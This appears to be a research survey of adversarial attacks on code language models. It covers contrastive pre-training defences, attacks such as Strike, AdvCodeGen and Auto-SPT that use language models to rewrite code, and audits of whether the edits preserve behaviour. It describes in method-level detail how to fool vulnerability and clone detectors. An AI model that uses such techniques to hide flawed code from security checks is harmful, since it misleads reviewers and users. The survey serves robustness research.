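Suppose the program is `sum_positive`. Its partner is the version with a `while` loop, at a similarity of 0.9. The batch also contains a function that adds up all entries of an array, at 0.6, and one that opens a file, at 0.1. With t = 0.1, the loss is

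−log [ e⁹ / (e⁹ + e⁶ + e¹) ] = −log (8,103 / 8,509) ≈ 0.05.

The loss is small because the partner is clearly the closest. Nearly all the rest of the sum comes from the other summing function, since the file function contributes less than 3 to a total of over 8,000. If a misleading variable name lowered the partner's similarity to 0.65, the loss would rise to 0.48, and training would push the two versions back together.

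*Contrastive Code Representation Learning* (2020) used this method to train ContraCode, an encoder that learns to pick out the equivalent program among many distractors. One aim was to improve robustness. In the paper's clone detection test, three small adversarial edits made RoBERTa, a standard language model, perform worse than random guessing.

### Adversarial programs as training pairs

ContraCode makes its equivalent programs with random edits, many of which the encoder already handles well. *CLAWSAT* (Jia, Srikant and colleagues, 2022) adds harder edits. Its pre-training method, CLAW, picks a place in the program, such as a variable name or an inserted `print` statement, and uses the encoder's gradients to find the word to put there that most increases the contrastive loss. It then trains the encoder to give the original, a randomly edited version and this adversarial version similar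 representations.

The second half of the method fine-tunes the encoder with staggered adversarial training (SAT), which creates new adversarial programs only once per pass through the data. Ordinary adversarial training creates them for every batch, which can overwrite what the encoder learned earlier. The table shows F1 scores for summarising Python code, with and without an attack on one place in each program.

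| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | F1, unedited | F1, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | standard | 33.33 | 26.16 |
| ContraCode | standard | 36.28 | 28.97 |
| CLAW | standard | 36.57 | 29.97 |
| ContraCode | staggered | 41.01 | 39.80 |
| CLAW | staggered | 42.12 | 40.70 |

CLAWSAT, the full method in the last row, scores 11.7 points higher under attack than ContraCode with standard fine-tuning. ContraCode gains 10.8 of those points from the staggered schedule alone, and the adversarial training pairs add the other 0.9.

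The pairs make more difference when fine-tuning leaves the encoder unchanged. In that test, CLAW raised the score under attack from 15.47 to 19.05 on Python, but only from 16.63 to 17.14 on Java. The encoder became more stable, but full fine-tuning seems to remove most of the benefit. On the other tasks, CLAWSAT's lead over standard ContraCode was smaller, at 5.8 points for Java summarisation, 2.4 for code completion and 0.4 for clone detection.

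Jia and colleagues used the same gradient method to create adversarial programs for training and for testing, so these scores may overstate how well the models would resist a different attack. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* provides a more independent test of contrastive pre-training by including two versions of *ContraBERT* (2023), which continues the training of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on pairs made with nine kinds of edit, including renaming and dead code.

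Attacks using GPT-4's edits succeeded on 15.72% of programs against the contrastive version of CodeBERT and 17.83% against the original. For GraphCodeBERT, the rates were 16.64% with contrastive pre-training and 17.92% without it. ALERT's search succeeded on 67% to 80% of programs across five models, including both contrastive ones. Contrastive pre-training therefore helped a little against fixed edits, but the models remained highly vulnerable to search.

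Contrastive training on adversarial programs during fine-tuning can have a larger effect, but the protection varies by attack. The RNNS study retrained CodeBERT this way on a Java classification task, using programs from its own attack. RNNS's success rate fell from 75.12% to 19.67% and MHM's from 74.03% to 6.65%, but ALERT's fell only from 50.50% to 42.91%.

### Could a contrastive encoder choose the edits?

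An attacker could train an encoder with a contrastive loss and use it to select or rank edits, but no published attack appears to do this. The documented uses of contrastive learning mainly aim to defend models or improve their accuracy. *What You See Is What You Get* (2024), for example, trains a defect detector to give normal and adversarially altered samples similar vectors. *ComPass* (2026) uses contrastive learning to judge whether automatically generated bug fixes are correct, and lists earlier uses in code retrieval, clone detection and API recommendation.

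A contrastive encoder may learn to ignore the differences an attacker wants to exploit. If it gives thirty renamed versions of a program almost the same vector, it offers little help in choosing among them. CLAW does use a contrastive loss to select edits, but only to find weaknesses in the encoder it is training.

The closest attack is *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026), which targets systems that find code matching a written query. These systems rank code by how similar its vector is to the query's, and contrastive learning has become a dominant way to train them. The attack uses the gradients of an existing search model, rather than training its own encoder, to choose replacement names that move a piece of code closer to a chosen query. Programs edited to fool small search models also fooled larger and closed-source ones, which is clearer evidence of transfer than DAMP provided.

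## Edits proposed by language models

Most of the structural edits described so far follow fixed rules, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. A language model can propose edits that nobody has written a rule for. It can fill in a masked name or token, rewrite a block of code, or write a program that transforms other programs. In all the attacks below, the language model only supplies or carries out edits, and a separate search loop decides which edited programs to keep.

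### Filling in a masked token

ALERT uses masked-token prediction to find new variable names. *CodeAttack* (Jha and Reddy, 2023) extends the technique to almost any token. It attacks models that translate between Java and C#, repair Java bugs, or summarise code.

Like ALERT, CodeAttack ranks tokens by how much masking each one lowers the victim model's scores for the correct output. CodeBERT then predicts 50 replacements for each of the most important tokens. A filter keeps replacements of the same kind as the original, such as a keyword for a keyword, but allows one extra or one missing operator. A greedy search substitutes tokens one at a time until the victim's output quality has dropped far enough, changing at most 40% of the tokens.

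CodeAttack's edits don't preserve behaviour. An extra or missing operator, which Jha and Reddy compare to a typo, can change a calculation or leave brackets unbalanced. CodeAttack also replaces a variable in one place instead of renaming it throughout, so the new name may be undefined. Three annotators checked a sample of edited programs and judged 70% of the C# programs, 60% of the Java and 76% of the Python to be syntactically correct.

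CodeAttack's success rates of 82.8% to 99.5%, across nine task-victim combinations, are therefore not comparable with those of behaviour-preserving attacks. If an edit changes what a program does, even a perfect translation of the edited program would score worse, because the score compares it with a translation of the original.

CodeBERT-Attack, also from 2023, masks parts of a program to find its weak points and replaces identifiers with names that CodeBERT suggests. These edits preserve the program's behaviour as long as the attack renames every occurrence and the new name is not already in use.

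### Strike: rewriting a program block by block

Strike, the attack by Duan and colleagues, uses a language model to rewrite small blocks of code. It first inserts dead code, then rewrites loops and branches, reorders statements, and finally renames identifiers. Each stage starts from the best program found so far, and the attack ends as soon as the victim model outputs a wrong answer.

The three structural stages all work in the same way:

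1. **Split.** A parser divides the program into statements (declarations, assignments and calls) and control structures (loops and branches). Where blocks are nested, Strike keeps only the innermost ones, so that two edits never overlap.
2. **Rewrite.** Each request sends one block to the language model and asks for ten rewrites. For dead code, the prompt asks for one to four lines that look like a developer's temporary checks. It forbids input and output, calls to external methods, and changes to existing variables.
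3. **Filter.** Strike removes duplicates and rewrites that don't parse. It then compares the remaining rewrites with the original block, using vectors from CodeBERT, and keeps the five most similar.
4. **Explore.** Strike tries the surviving rewrites on the victim model, alone and in combination.

The language model receives only the instruction and the block, not the victim's prediction, so it can't target its edits at the victim's weaknesses. The exploration step has to find out which edits work. The similarity filter probably makes effective edits harder to find, because it discards the rewrites that change the block most. RNNS, which restricts names in a similar way, succeeded more often without that restriction.

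Exploration starts with a batch of three candidates. If the best one lowers the victim's confidence in the correct label, it becomes the new starting point, and the next batch applies three untried edits to it. After two consecutive batches without improvement, the batch size falls by one. Any later improvement restores it to three. The search stops after two unsuccessful batches of one, so if no edit helps, a stage uses 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 12 queries.

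### One pass with small numbers

Suppose a function has four blocks, and a detector correctly labels it safe with confidence 0.92 (all confidence values here are invented). The dead-code stage makes four requests and receives 40 rewrites. If at least five rewrites of each block parse, the filter keeps 20. Exploration might then go as follows.

| Batch | Confidence with each candidate | Best so far | Size of next batch |
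|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.84, 0.88 | 0.84 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.86, 0.79, 0.85 | 0.79 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.83, 0.80, 0.81 | 0.79 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.82, 0.80, 0.85 | 0.79 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.80, 0.76 | 0.76 | 3 |

Batches 3 and 4 bring no improvement, so the search narrows to two candidates. One of these lowers confidence to 0.76, and the search widens again. If nothing else helps, the stage ends within 12 more queries, for a total of at most 26.

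The example follows the paper's description, in which the search always continues from the best program so far. The paper's pseudocode instead continues from the best program in the latest batch, even if an earlier program was better.

Suppose that rewriting the loops and branches then lowers confidence to 0.70, and reordering statements doesn't lower it further. The attack moves on to renaming variables, which doesn't use the language model. Strike samples 256 programs from public data, keeps the 32 least similar to the target, and collects the names used in them. For each variable, it keeps as possible substitutes the 30 names closest to its current name according to FastText, a method that builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling.

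The greedy search described earlier then picks the best renaming at each step. If the first renaming lowers confidence to 0.58 and the second to 0.47, the detector's answer changes and the attack succeeds. With four variables, the first step needs up to 120 queries and the second up to 90, far more than the dead-code stage needed in this example. The structural stages can also run much longer if they keep finding improvements. In one BigCloneBench example from the paper, Strike succeeded after 152 queries while it was still inserting dead code.

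### What the language model costs and contributes

In addition to its queries to the victim model, Strike makes an average of 5.4 language-model requests per program for clone detection, 3.7 for vulnerability detection and 4.2 for summarisation. Since each request returns ten rewrites, the language model produces roughly 37 to 54 rewrites per program. Duan and colleagues also tried up to 40 rewrites per block, but success rates hardly improved beyond the default of ten.

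By default, Strike uses OpenChat-3.5, an open model from 2023. Duan and colleagues also tested GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average number of queries to the victim.

| Victim and task | With OpenChat-3.5 | With GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, clones | 41.98% (906) | 41.18% (918) |
| CodeBERT, vulnerability | 98.88% (1,505) | 98.68% (1,465) |
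| CodeBERT, summarisation | 89.98% (155) | 88.95% (152) |
| CodeGPT, clones | 32.45% (932) | 34.69% (816) |
| CodeGPT, vulnerability | 98.82% (1,409) | 91.54% (332) |
| CodeGPT, summarisation | 66.31% (241) | 70.97% (273) |

The newer model has no consistent advantage. It makes almost no difference on CodeBERT, while on CodeGPT it helps with two tasks and hurts on the third. The CodeGPT vulnerability result is puzzling because the number of queries fell by three-quarters, but the success rate also fell by seven percentage points. The attack would need fewer queries if GPT-5-nano's edits fooled the detector more often before renaming began, but that should not lower the success rate. Duan and colleagues don't explain the result.

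The results are probably similar because the prompts ask for simple edits that both models can make, and the rest of the attack consists of search and renaming. The experiment doesn't show how much a leading model of 2026 would improve the results, especially if the prompt gave it more freedom.

### AdvCodeGen: fixed rules carried out by a language model

In *AdvCodeGen*, Jung, Li and colleagues (2026) give the language model a narrower task. Their attack on vulnerability detectors uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to apply 19 rules for editing C and C++ code.

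| Category | Rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control statements | 6 | `if (c) A; else B;` becomes `switch (c) { case 1: A; break; default: B; }` |
| Nesting depth | 4 | `if (c) { foo(); }` becomes `if (c) { if (1) { foo(); } }` |
| Identifiers and types | 4 | `return x + y;` becomes `int tmp = x + y; return tmp;` |
| Operators | 5 | `ptr->x = 1;` becomes `(*ptr).x = 1;` |

AdvCodeGen picks an applicable rule at random for each block and prompts GPT-4o-mini to apply it without changing the program's behaviour. It then parses the result and discards or regenerates any program with syntax errors. If the detector still finds the flaw in a valid program, the attack tries other rules or prompts, up to a retry limit. It can apply up to four edits in succession.

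This works with label-only access. The detector's answer determines when the search stops, and chance determines which rule it tries next.

The validation stage is weak because a program that parses can still behave differently from the original. Applied literally, the `switch` rule in the table is wrong whenever the condition is true but not equal to 1. In `if (flags & 4)`, for example, a true condition has the value 4, so the `switch` version would run the `else` branch. A language model may write a correct version anyway, which is a reason to use one, but AdvCodeGen doesn't check whether it did.

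BigVul and Devign have no unit tests, so Jung and colleagues tested the rules on 160 C++ exercises from another benchmark, HumanEval-X. All 160 programs still passed their tests after one edit, 147 after two, 145 after three and 149 after four. The paper reports an average of 91.88%, which matches the average for two to four edits. Including the first edit would raise it to 93.9%.

These figures may overstate how often successful attacks preserve behaviour. The exercises are self-contained, while functions from real projects depend on code that the language model isn't given. GPT-4o-mini might also repair a flaw while rewriting the code around it. The detector would then correctly label the function safe, but the result would still count as a successful attack.

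### AdvCodeGen's success rates

Jung and colleagues attacked six detectors, the largest with three billion parameters. They counted a success only when the attack made a detector label a vulnerable function safe. They also removed test functions that were nearly identical to others or too long for the language model.

| Detector | ALERT, BigVul | AdvCodeGen, BigVul | ALERT, Devign | AdvCodeGen, Devign |
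|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 2.78% | 72.33% | 36.93% | 44.16% |
| CodeBERT | 2.54% | 67.82% | 22.22% | 18.88% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 52.07% | 14.37% | 40.02% | 36.30% |
| UniXcoder | 2.82% | 72.09% | 14.41% | 27.56% |
| StarCoder2 | 0.66% | 81.51% | 1.87% | 52.91% |
| CodeGen2.5 | 1.25% | 65.92% | 15.29% | 60.25% |

AdvCodeGen has an average success rate of 51.18%, while CODA, the best of the four older attacks in the comparison, averages 16.64%. The paper gives two results for AdvCodeGen against CodeBERT on Devign, 18.88% and 29.15%. The table uses the lower figure because it fits the reported average, but the higher one would put AdvCodeGen ahead of ALERT on that test.

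The 60.25% on Devign means little, because the CodeGen2.5 detector was right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing.

The BigVul detectors are much more accurate, but very small changes fool them. A single edit that adds redundant brackets, as in `(x + (y * z))`, succeeded on 50% to 57% of the functions it applied to, for every detector except GraphCodeBERT. Asking GPT-4o-mini to transform the code, without giving it rules or mentioning an attack, succeeded on 48% to 56% of functions for the same five detectors.

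Much of the success on BigVul may therefore come from passing the code through a language model rather than from the rules, since the model could also change spacing or comments. One could test this by asking GPT-4o-mini to copy each function unchanged and running the detectors on the copies. A separate CodeBERT classifier could tell the edited programs from original code with 82% to 84% accuracy.

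Jung and colleagues also wrote a conventional program that applies the same 19 rules. They found that the language model's versions varied more in length, but they didn't compare how often each set of versions fooled a detector. Their experiments therefore don't show that a language model is better for this task than a conventional code-rewriting program.

The paper also tests whether GPT-4o-mini can plan an attack itself. When it was given no aim, its rewrites succeeded on an average of 33.94% of functions across all detectors and both datasets. Telling it to evade vulnerability detectors lowered the average to 30.21%, so knowing the goal apparently didn't help it choose better edits. This is weak evidence about current models, especially those that can see the detector's output and adjust their next edit.

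GraphCodeBERT is the main exception to AdvCodeGen's lead over ALERT. Jung and colleagues suggest that GraphCodeBERT's use of data flow makes it less sensitive to structure and more sensitive to names, the only thing ALERT changes. However, the GraphCodeBERT detector found only 40% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul, while the others found between 64% and 97%. Its apparent resistance to structural edits could partly reflect which functions it recognised as vulnerable before the edits.

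Retraining three detectors on successful adversarial programs raised their accuracy on other such programs from 30–37% to 81–98%. The test sets contained only about 43 programs each. The starting figures are also odd, because a detector should misclassify every program that has fooled it.

### Auto-SPT: writing the transformation program

Strike and AdvCodeGen must query a language model again for every program they attack. *Auto-SPT*, by researchers at Google and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, uses a language model once to write a set of transformation programs, which an ordinary search can then apply to any number of targets. Its experiments test clone detectors on Python programs.

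In the design step, Gemini 2.5 Pro receives five sample programs and a list of the transformations proposed so far. It must describe a new transformation that differs from those on the list and works on all five programs. Twenty requests produce 20 transformations, with names such as "Modular State Threading with Generator Chaining" and "Recursive List Comprehension Flattening".

The same model then writes 20 candidate programs for each transformation. Auto-SPT tests each candidate on sample programs with unit tests and gives it the score

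R(T) = (1/n) Σ A(xᵢ, T(xᵢ)) · L(xᵢ, T(xᵢ)).

A is 1 if the transformed program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. L is the distance the clone detector assigns to the original and transformed programs, from 0 (certainly clones) to 1 (certainly not clones). Suppose a candidate preserves three of four programs, with distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, but breaks the fourth. Its score is (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0)/4 = 0.3, because the broken program counts as 0 whatever its distance. Auto-SPT keeps the candidate with the highest score.

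A transformation may still fail on some programs or leave them unchanged. Of 1,000 test programs, the most widely applicable transformation correctly changed 840, and the least widely applicable correctly changed 11. Each program had at least nine transformations that worked on it.

Auto-SPT attacks a program using beam search. In each round it applies every transformation to every program in the beam, removes the results that fail their unit tests, and keeps the five that the detector scores as most distant from the original. With 20 transformations, the first round tests up to 20 programs and each later round up to 100, so ten rounds test at most 920. The language model influences only which transformations are available, while the unit tests and the detector determine which ones Auto-SPT uses on a particular program.

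### How Auto-SPT defines diversity

The paper argues that a set of transformations should be diverse, because several versions of the same edit add little. To measure this, it first defines the diameter of a set. Take every program that k transformations from the set can produce from x. The diameter D is the largest distance between any two of them, as judged by the detector. The diversity of a set T is then

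Δ(T) = D(T) / (average of D(T without t) over all t in T).

If a set of three transformations has a diameter of 0.8, and removing each one in turn leaves diameters of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 0.6 and the diversity is 0.8/0.6 ≈ 1.33. If the set contained only near-duplicates, removing one would not change the diameter, so the diversity would be 1.

The paper also states a theorem that k transformations can never move a program further from the original than the product of the diversities of k growing subsets. This bound would hold for any set of transformations, so it can't distinguish a strong set from a weak one, because the distance can never exceed 1 and the product is never below 1. Removing a transformation can't increase the diameter, so each diversity is at least 1 wherever it is defined.

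The evidence for diversity comes from the experiments. The table shows the average distance between the original and the strongest edited version the search found in ten rounds. The four basic edits are renaming, rewriting conditions, switching between `for` and `while`, and swapping `if` and `else` branches. The hand-written versions come from ReCode, a 2022 robustness benchmark.

| Detector | Four basic edits, hand-written | Four basic edits, Auto-SPT | Five Auto-SPT versions of each | 20 new transformations |
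|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.243 | 0.514 | 0.533 | 0.947 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.092 | 0.115 | 0.147 | 0.721 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.285 | 0.292 | 0.390 | 0.803 |
| Snowflake Arctic Embed | 0.067 | 0.097 | 0.194 | 0.929 |

New kinds of transformation made by far the biggest difference. The fairest comparison is between the third and fourth columns of results, which each use a set of 20 transformation programs produced by the same method. The new transformations increased the average distance by at least 0.41 on every detector. This is good evidence that variety matters more than the number of options, although the new transformations may also be individually stronger.

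The gain from replacing the hand-written edits with Auto-SPT's versions is harder to interpret. It is large only on CodeBERT, and Auto-SPT chose its versions partly by how much they affected a clone detector, while the hand-written ones were not selected this way. Auto-SPT's versions were also less reliable in three of the four cases. For example, its renaming program correctly changed 760 of 1,000 programs, compared with 989 for the hand-written one. But the unit tests remove the failures during an attack.

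These results are average distances rather than success rates, so they can't be compared directly with Strike's or AdvCodeGen's. The paper doesn't measure naturalness, and its prompt calls the transformation program an "obfuscator". Code full of artificial state machines and generators may be a realistic test for detecting disguised copies, but a human reviewer would probably find it suspicious.

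Retraining CodeBERT gave it only limited protection. Training on the hand-written edits helped mainly against those edits. Training on Auto-SPT's versions of the four basic edits helped against both the hand-written and Auto-SPT versions, but only slightly against the 20 new transformations.

Designing the transformations and writing the candidate programs took 420 requests, at an estimated cost of less than $50. Strike makes 5.4 requests per program when attacking clone detection, so it would reach 420 after about 78 programs. Its requests are much smaller and can run on a local model, so the number of requests alone doesn't show which method costs less. But writing the transformations once has a clear advantage for a test set of several thousand programs, provided that the programs come with unit tests.

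## Whether the edited programs still behave the same

Auto-SPT can discard broken programs during an attack because its targets come with unit tests. Most attacks on code models work on isolated functions without tests, so they rely on their editing rules to preserve behavior. When a rule is wrong, the attack may record a success on a program that behaves differently from the original, and the victim model's new answer may be correct for the edited program.

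### Why no check can settle every case

Program equivalence is undecidable in general because of a result that Alan Turing proved in 1936: no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Take any program P that reads and prints nothing, and compare two functions:

```c
int a(void) { return 0; }
int b(void) { run_P(); return 0; }
```

If P stops, both functions return 0. If P runs forever, `b` never returns. The two functions behave alike exactly when P stops, so an algorithm that could always tell whether two programs are equivalent would also solve Turing's problem.

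One can still prove that a particular edit is safe, or that a rule is safe for every program that meets certain conditions. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) attaches such conditions to each of 51 editing rules. Its rule for swapping operands, for example, applies only to commutative expressions. Changing `a + b` to `b + a` is correct for integers but wrong for Java strings, because `+` joins them in order.

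### What each check establishes

The table lists the checks roughly from weakest to strongest, except that a language model's judgement comes last because it guarantees nothing. It can still catch mistakes that the weaker checks miss.

| Check | What a pass establishes | A faulty edit that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The text follows the language's grammar | One that uses an undeclared variable |
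| Scope and name-collision rules | Every renamed occurrence still refers to the same variable | A wrong loop rewrite |
| Data-dependency rules | No statement has moved ahead of one whose result it visibly needs | Two `print` statements in swapped order |
| Compilation | Names and types fit together | A loop that never ends |
| Tests and sanitizers | The programs agree on the inputs tried | One that fails on any other input |
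| Formal proof | The programs agree on all inputs, within the proof's model of the language | One whose effects the model leaves out |
| Language model's judgement | Nothing for certain | Any mistake the model overlooks |

The right check depends on the edit. For ordinary renaming, checking the edit against complete scope rules comes close to proving that the program behaves the same, because the computation doesn't change if the new name replaces the old one everywhere and doesn't clash with another name. This check is stronger evidence than a thousand passing tests, but it shows almost nothing about whether a rewritten loop behaves the same.

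Data-dependency rules are harder to get right, especially in C. Swapping `*p = 5;` and `y = x;` changes `y` if `p` points to `x`, even though the two statements share no variable name.

Some evaluations use only the weakest checks, syntax and compilation. Jha and Reddy had people judge only the syntax of CodeAttack's programs, arguing that the attack concerns how people understand code rather than whether it compiles or runs. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (2021) multiplies the relative drop in the victim model's score by the share of adversarial programs that compile, so an attack that halves the score with 80% of its programs compiling gets 40%. This measure counts a program as valid if it compiles, even if it then loops forever.

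*NatGVD* (2025), an attack on graph-based vulnerability detectors, checks its edited programs by compilation and manual review. All its edited Devign files compiled. Two of its authors then compared 100 edited files with the originals and found no change in behaviour, though they were judging their own tool. If those files were a random sample, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

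Tests can screen either a rule or an individual edited program. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) tests each rule written by a language model on programs from programming contests, which are self-contained and have predictable output, and discards any rule that changes a program's behaviour. A rule that passes may still fail on code with features that contest programs rarely use. Testing every edited program, as Auto-SPT does, avoids this problem.

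Formal proof is rare in this literature, but *CF-GKAT* (2024) applies it to control flow. It defines a program's meaning by the sequences of tests and actions the program can go through, including early exits from loops and jumps to labels. Systems of this kind treat each basic statement as a symbol and ignore what it computes, which makes equivalence decidable. They can confirm that a loop rewrite runs the same statements in the same order, but not that `x + x` equals `2 * x`.

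Researchers who edit compiled programs face the same difficulty. *Fool Me If You Can* (2026), a study of models that compare machine code, does not guarantee that its edits are correct, because nobody has formally verified the techniques and the study only partly validates them.

### Rules that fail as printed

CloneGen's rule for turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, as printed in *Challenging Machine Learning-based Clone Detectors via Semantic-preserving Code Transformations*, moves the increment to the end of the loop body. This is wrong if the body contains `continue`. The following loop adds the numbers from 0 to 4 but skips 2, so the sum is 8.

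```c
int sum = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < 5; i++) {
    if (i == 2) continue;
    sum += i;
}
```

The rule produces this version:

```c
int sum = 0;
int i = 0;
while (i < 5) {
    if (i == 2) continue;
    sum += i;
    i++;
}
```

In a `for` loop, `continue` jumps to the increment, but in a `while` loop it jumps straight to the condition. When `i` reaches 2, the `while` version skips `i++`, so `i` stays below 5 and the loop never ends, even though the program parses, compiles and has valid variable names.

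A correct rule needs extra code. *AST-Based Automated Elimination of break and continue Statements in Java Code* (2026) replaces `continue` with a flag that switches off the rest of the current iteration. Applied to this loop, with the increment outside the part that the flag controls, the method gives:

```c
while (i < 5) {
    int keep = 1;
    if (i == 2) keep = 0;
    if (keep) sum += i;
    i++;
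}
```

For `break`, the same paper adds a second flag, `stay`, to the loop condition C and prints the result as "C and stay". The order matters when evaluating C has a side effect. For example, the condition in `while ((c = in.read()) != -1)` reads a character. After a `break`, the original loop reads nothing more, but a rewritten loop that tests C first would read one more character before checking the flag. Testing the flag first avoids this.

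According to *Treating for-Loops as First-Class Citizens in Proofs* (2020), a sound rewrite of a Java loop body must record early exits. It must also reset and restore that record around any `finally` block, which runs no matter how the code before it ended.

*What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2024) describes a similar loop rule for Python. The rule adds the increment to the loop body and leaves the rest unchanged, so it has the same problem with `continue`. It can also change the loop variable's final value. After `for i in range(3)`, `i` is 2, but after the corresponding `while` loop it is 3, which matters if later code uses `i`. Maveli and colleagues apply the rule to programs with unit tests, which can catch such errors.

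CloneGen's `switch` rule turns each case into a branch. In C, a case without a `break` falls through to the next one:

```c
switch (n) {
    case 2: sum += 2;
    case 1: sum += 1;
}
```

If `n` is 2 and `sum` starts at 0, the result is 3. With one branch per case, only the first addition runs and the result is 2.

Another CloneGen operator deletes print statements meant for debugging. This changes the program's output, and is harmless only if the tool can distinguish debugging messages from answers. The distinction matters for OJClone because its programs come from an online judge, which grades them on their output.

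CoCoFuzzing's rules can change a program's behavior in less obvious ways. One rule adds and then subtracts the same number, but double-precision arithmetic rounds after each step. The expression `0.1 + 0.7 - 0.7` gives 0.09999999999999998, so a later test such as `x >= 0.1` changes from true to false. The paper's example, `1.0 + 0.1 - 0.1`, happens to give exactly 1.0. The rule is safe for Java integers because they wrap around on overflow, so the subtraction still undoes the addition.

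The rule that duplicates an assignment can cause a larger error. Wei and colleagues exclude assignments that call a method, to avoid side effects, but the rule can still duplicate `total = total + data[i];`, which adds the number twice. For an array containing 1 and 2, a Java version of `sum_positive` would return 6 instead of 3.

These failures probably have little effect on CoCoFuzzing's results. The operators that caused most of the drop in model performance insert unreachable blocks, which are much less likely to change what a program does. The effect on CloneGen's results is harder to judge, because it depends on how many OJClone programs contain `continue`, fall-through or deleted output.

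These examples all follow from the rules as printed in the papers. Both tools have public code, which may contain safeguards not described in the papers. CloneGen's repository includes a script that applies one numbered edit at a time to a C file, so anyone planning to reuse the tool can test it on the loop above.

### An audit of published tools

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, set out to reuse other researchers' editing rules and found that most of those they tried were faulty. They collected 28 papers with 94 different rules. Nine of the papers include a rule that converts `for` loops to `while` loops, and six include one that converts `switch` to `if`. Five include a rule that adds print statements, so output evidently doesn't count as part of a program's behaviour in some of them.

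Nineteen of the papers shared their code. Hort and colleagues narrowed these down to four that offered several rules for C or C++: NatGen, CodeImitator, RoPGen and LimitsOfML4Vuln. They applied 39 rules to functions from Devign and checked up to 20 results per rule by hand. Twenty-three rules changed the behaviour of at least one function. None of the remaining 16 came from NatGen, which Maveli and colleagues used to make the equivalent pairs in their benchmark.

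One faulty rule moves a variable's declaration into a loop:

```c
int i;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) { ... }
for (i = 0; i < m; i++) { ... }
```

After the edit, the first loop begins with `for (int i = 0; ...)` and the second loop uses a variable that no longer exists. A parser accepts this, but a compiler normally rejects it. If the file also has a global variable called `i`, the program compiles and the second loop overwrites the global variable.

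RoPGen's renaming rule failed on functions containing assembly code, apparently because it didn't look for names in the assembly. Other rules were designed for whole files and didn't work on single functions.

The audit counted a rule as failing if it produced a single bad result, even if it was right most of the time, so the 59% figure doesn't mean that 59% of published adversarial programs are broken. Hort and colleagues also applied the rules to a different dataset from the one they were intended for, which caused some of the errors. However, attack papers often do the same when they borrow a rule from an earlier tool.

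The 16 remaining rules may also be incorrect. A rule that breaks 5% of programs has a 36% chance of passing a check of 20 random results. Hort and colleagues recommend a shared library of rules with proofs of correctness.

Attacks can succeed without breaking the program. The 16 rules that passed still changed the predictions of two vulnerability detectors in 49% of cases. Several of these rules change only spacing, comments or dead code. But like the models ALERT attacked on the same dataset, these detectors were right only 62% to 65% of the time on unedited code.

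### Strike's static audit

Strike, the attack that asks a language model to rewrite blocks of code, has one of the more thorough validity checks in this literature. Duan and colleagues examine every final program with a separate set of rules for each kind of edit:

- **Dead code:** the original statements must be unchanged, and the new ones must not assign to existing variables, call functions or jump elsewhere.
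- **Control structures:** the condition, body, side effects, loop updates and jumps must match the original's.
- **Reordering:** the same statements must all be present, and any statement that visibly uses another's result must still come after it.
- **Renaming:** the new name must replace the old one throughout its scope without colliding with another name.

An edit counts as unverified if the audit can't establish that it is safe.

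| Edit | Passed | Failed | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead-code insertion | 98.72% | 0.61% | 0.67% |
| Control-structure replacement | 92.64% | 1.83% | 5.53% |
| Statement reordering | 97.91% | 0.96% | 1.13% |
| Identifier substitution | 99.58% | 0.19% | 0.23% |

The low pass rate for control structures fits the failures of CloneGen's loop and `switch` rules.

The rules still let some faulty edits through. Suppose the language model inserts `int average = total / size;` at the end of `sum_positive`. The line doesn't assign to an existing variable, call a function or contain a jump, so it passes. If the array is empty, the original function returns 0, but the edited one divides by zero and may crash. The prompt includes an instruction not to add code that throws exceptions, but the static rules don't check for this.

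It is also unclear how the audit fits with Strike's success rates. Duan and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the program passes every relevant check, yet Strike succeeded on 98.88% of programs against the CodeBERT vulnerability detector. If most of those programs contained a rewritten control structure, several percent should have failed or remained unverified. Perhaps few contained one, or perhaps Strike continues searching after a failed check, although in its pseudocode it stops as soon as the victim model gives a wrong answer.

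### Strike's execution test

For vulnerability detection, Duan and colleagues also ran the edited programs. They put each edited function back into its Juliet source file, left everything else unchanged, and compiled and ran the original and edited versions with the same inputs. They monitored the runs with sanitizers, which are tools that detect errors such as writing outside an array. They ran each original three times and excluded cases without a consistent verdict.

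For a vulnerable function, the edited version had to produce the same category of sanitizer error or runtime failure as the original. For a safe function, both versions had to finish normally, without sanitizer errors, and print the same output. The confirmed success rate counts only attacks that fooled the victim model and passed this check.

| Victim | Cases validated | Verdict preserved | ASR, validated cases | Confirmed success rate |
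|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 1,538 of 1,742 (88.29%) | 98.61% | 98.82% | 97.57% |
| CodeGPT | 1,571 of 1,782 (88.16%) | 98.78% | 98.71% | 97.62% |
| CodeT5 | 1,526 of 1,738 (87.80%) | 98.39% | 97.83% | 96.35% |

Requiring the same verdict lowers the success rate by only 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points. The roughly 12% of cases that the test didn't cover add more uncertainty. They include programs that didn't compile or run, and broken edits may be most common among those. If none of the cases outside the test counted as successes, the confirmed rates would be about 85% to 86%.

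Getting the same verdict does not prove that an edited program is equivalent to the original. The programs ran only on Juliet's own test inputs, so a safe function could behave differently on any other input. For vulnerable functions, the test compares the type of error but not the output. An edited function could compute a different result and still pass if it wrote past the end of an array as before.

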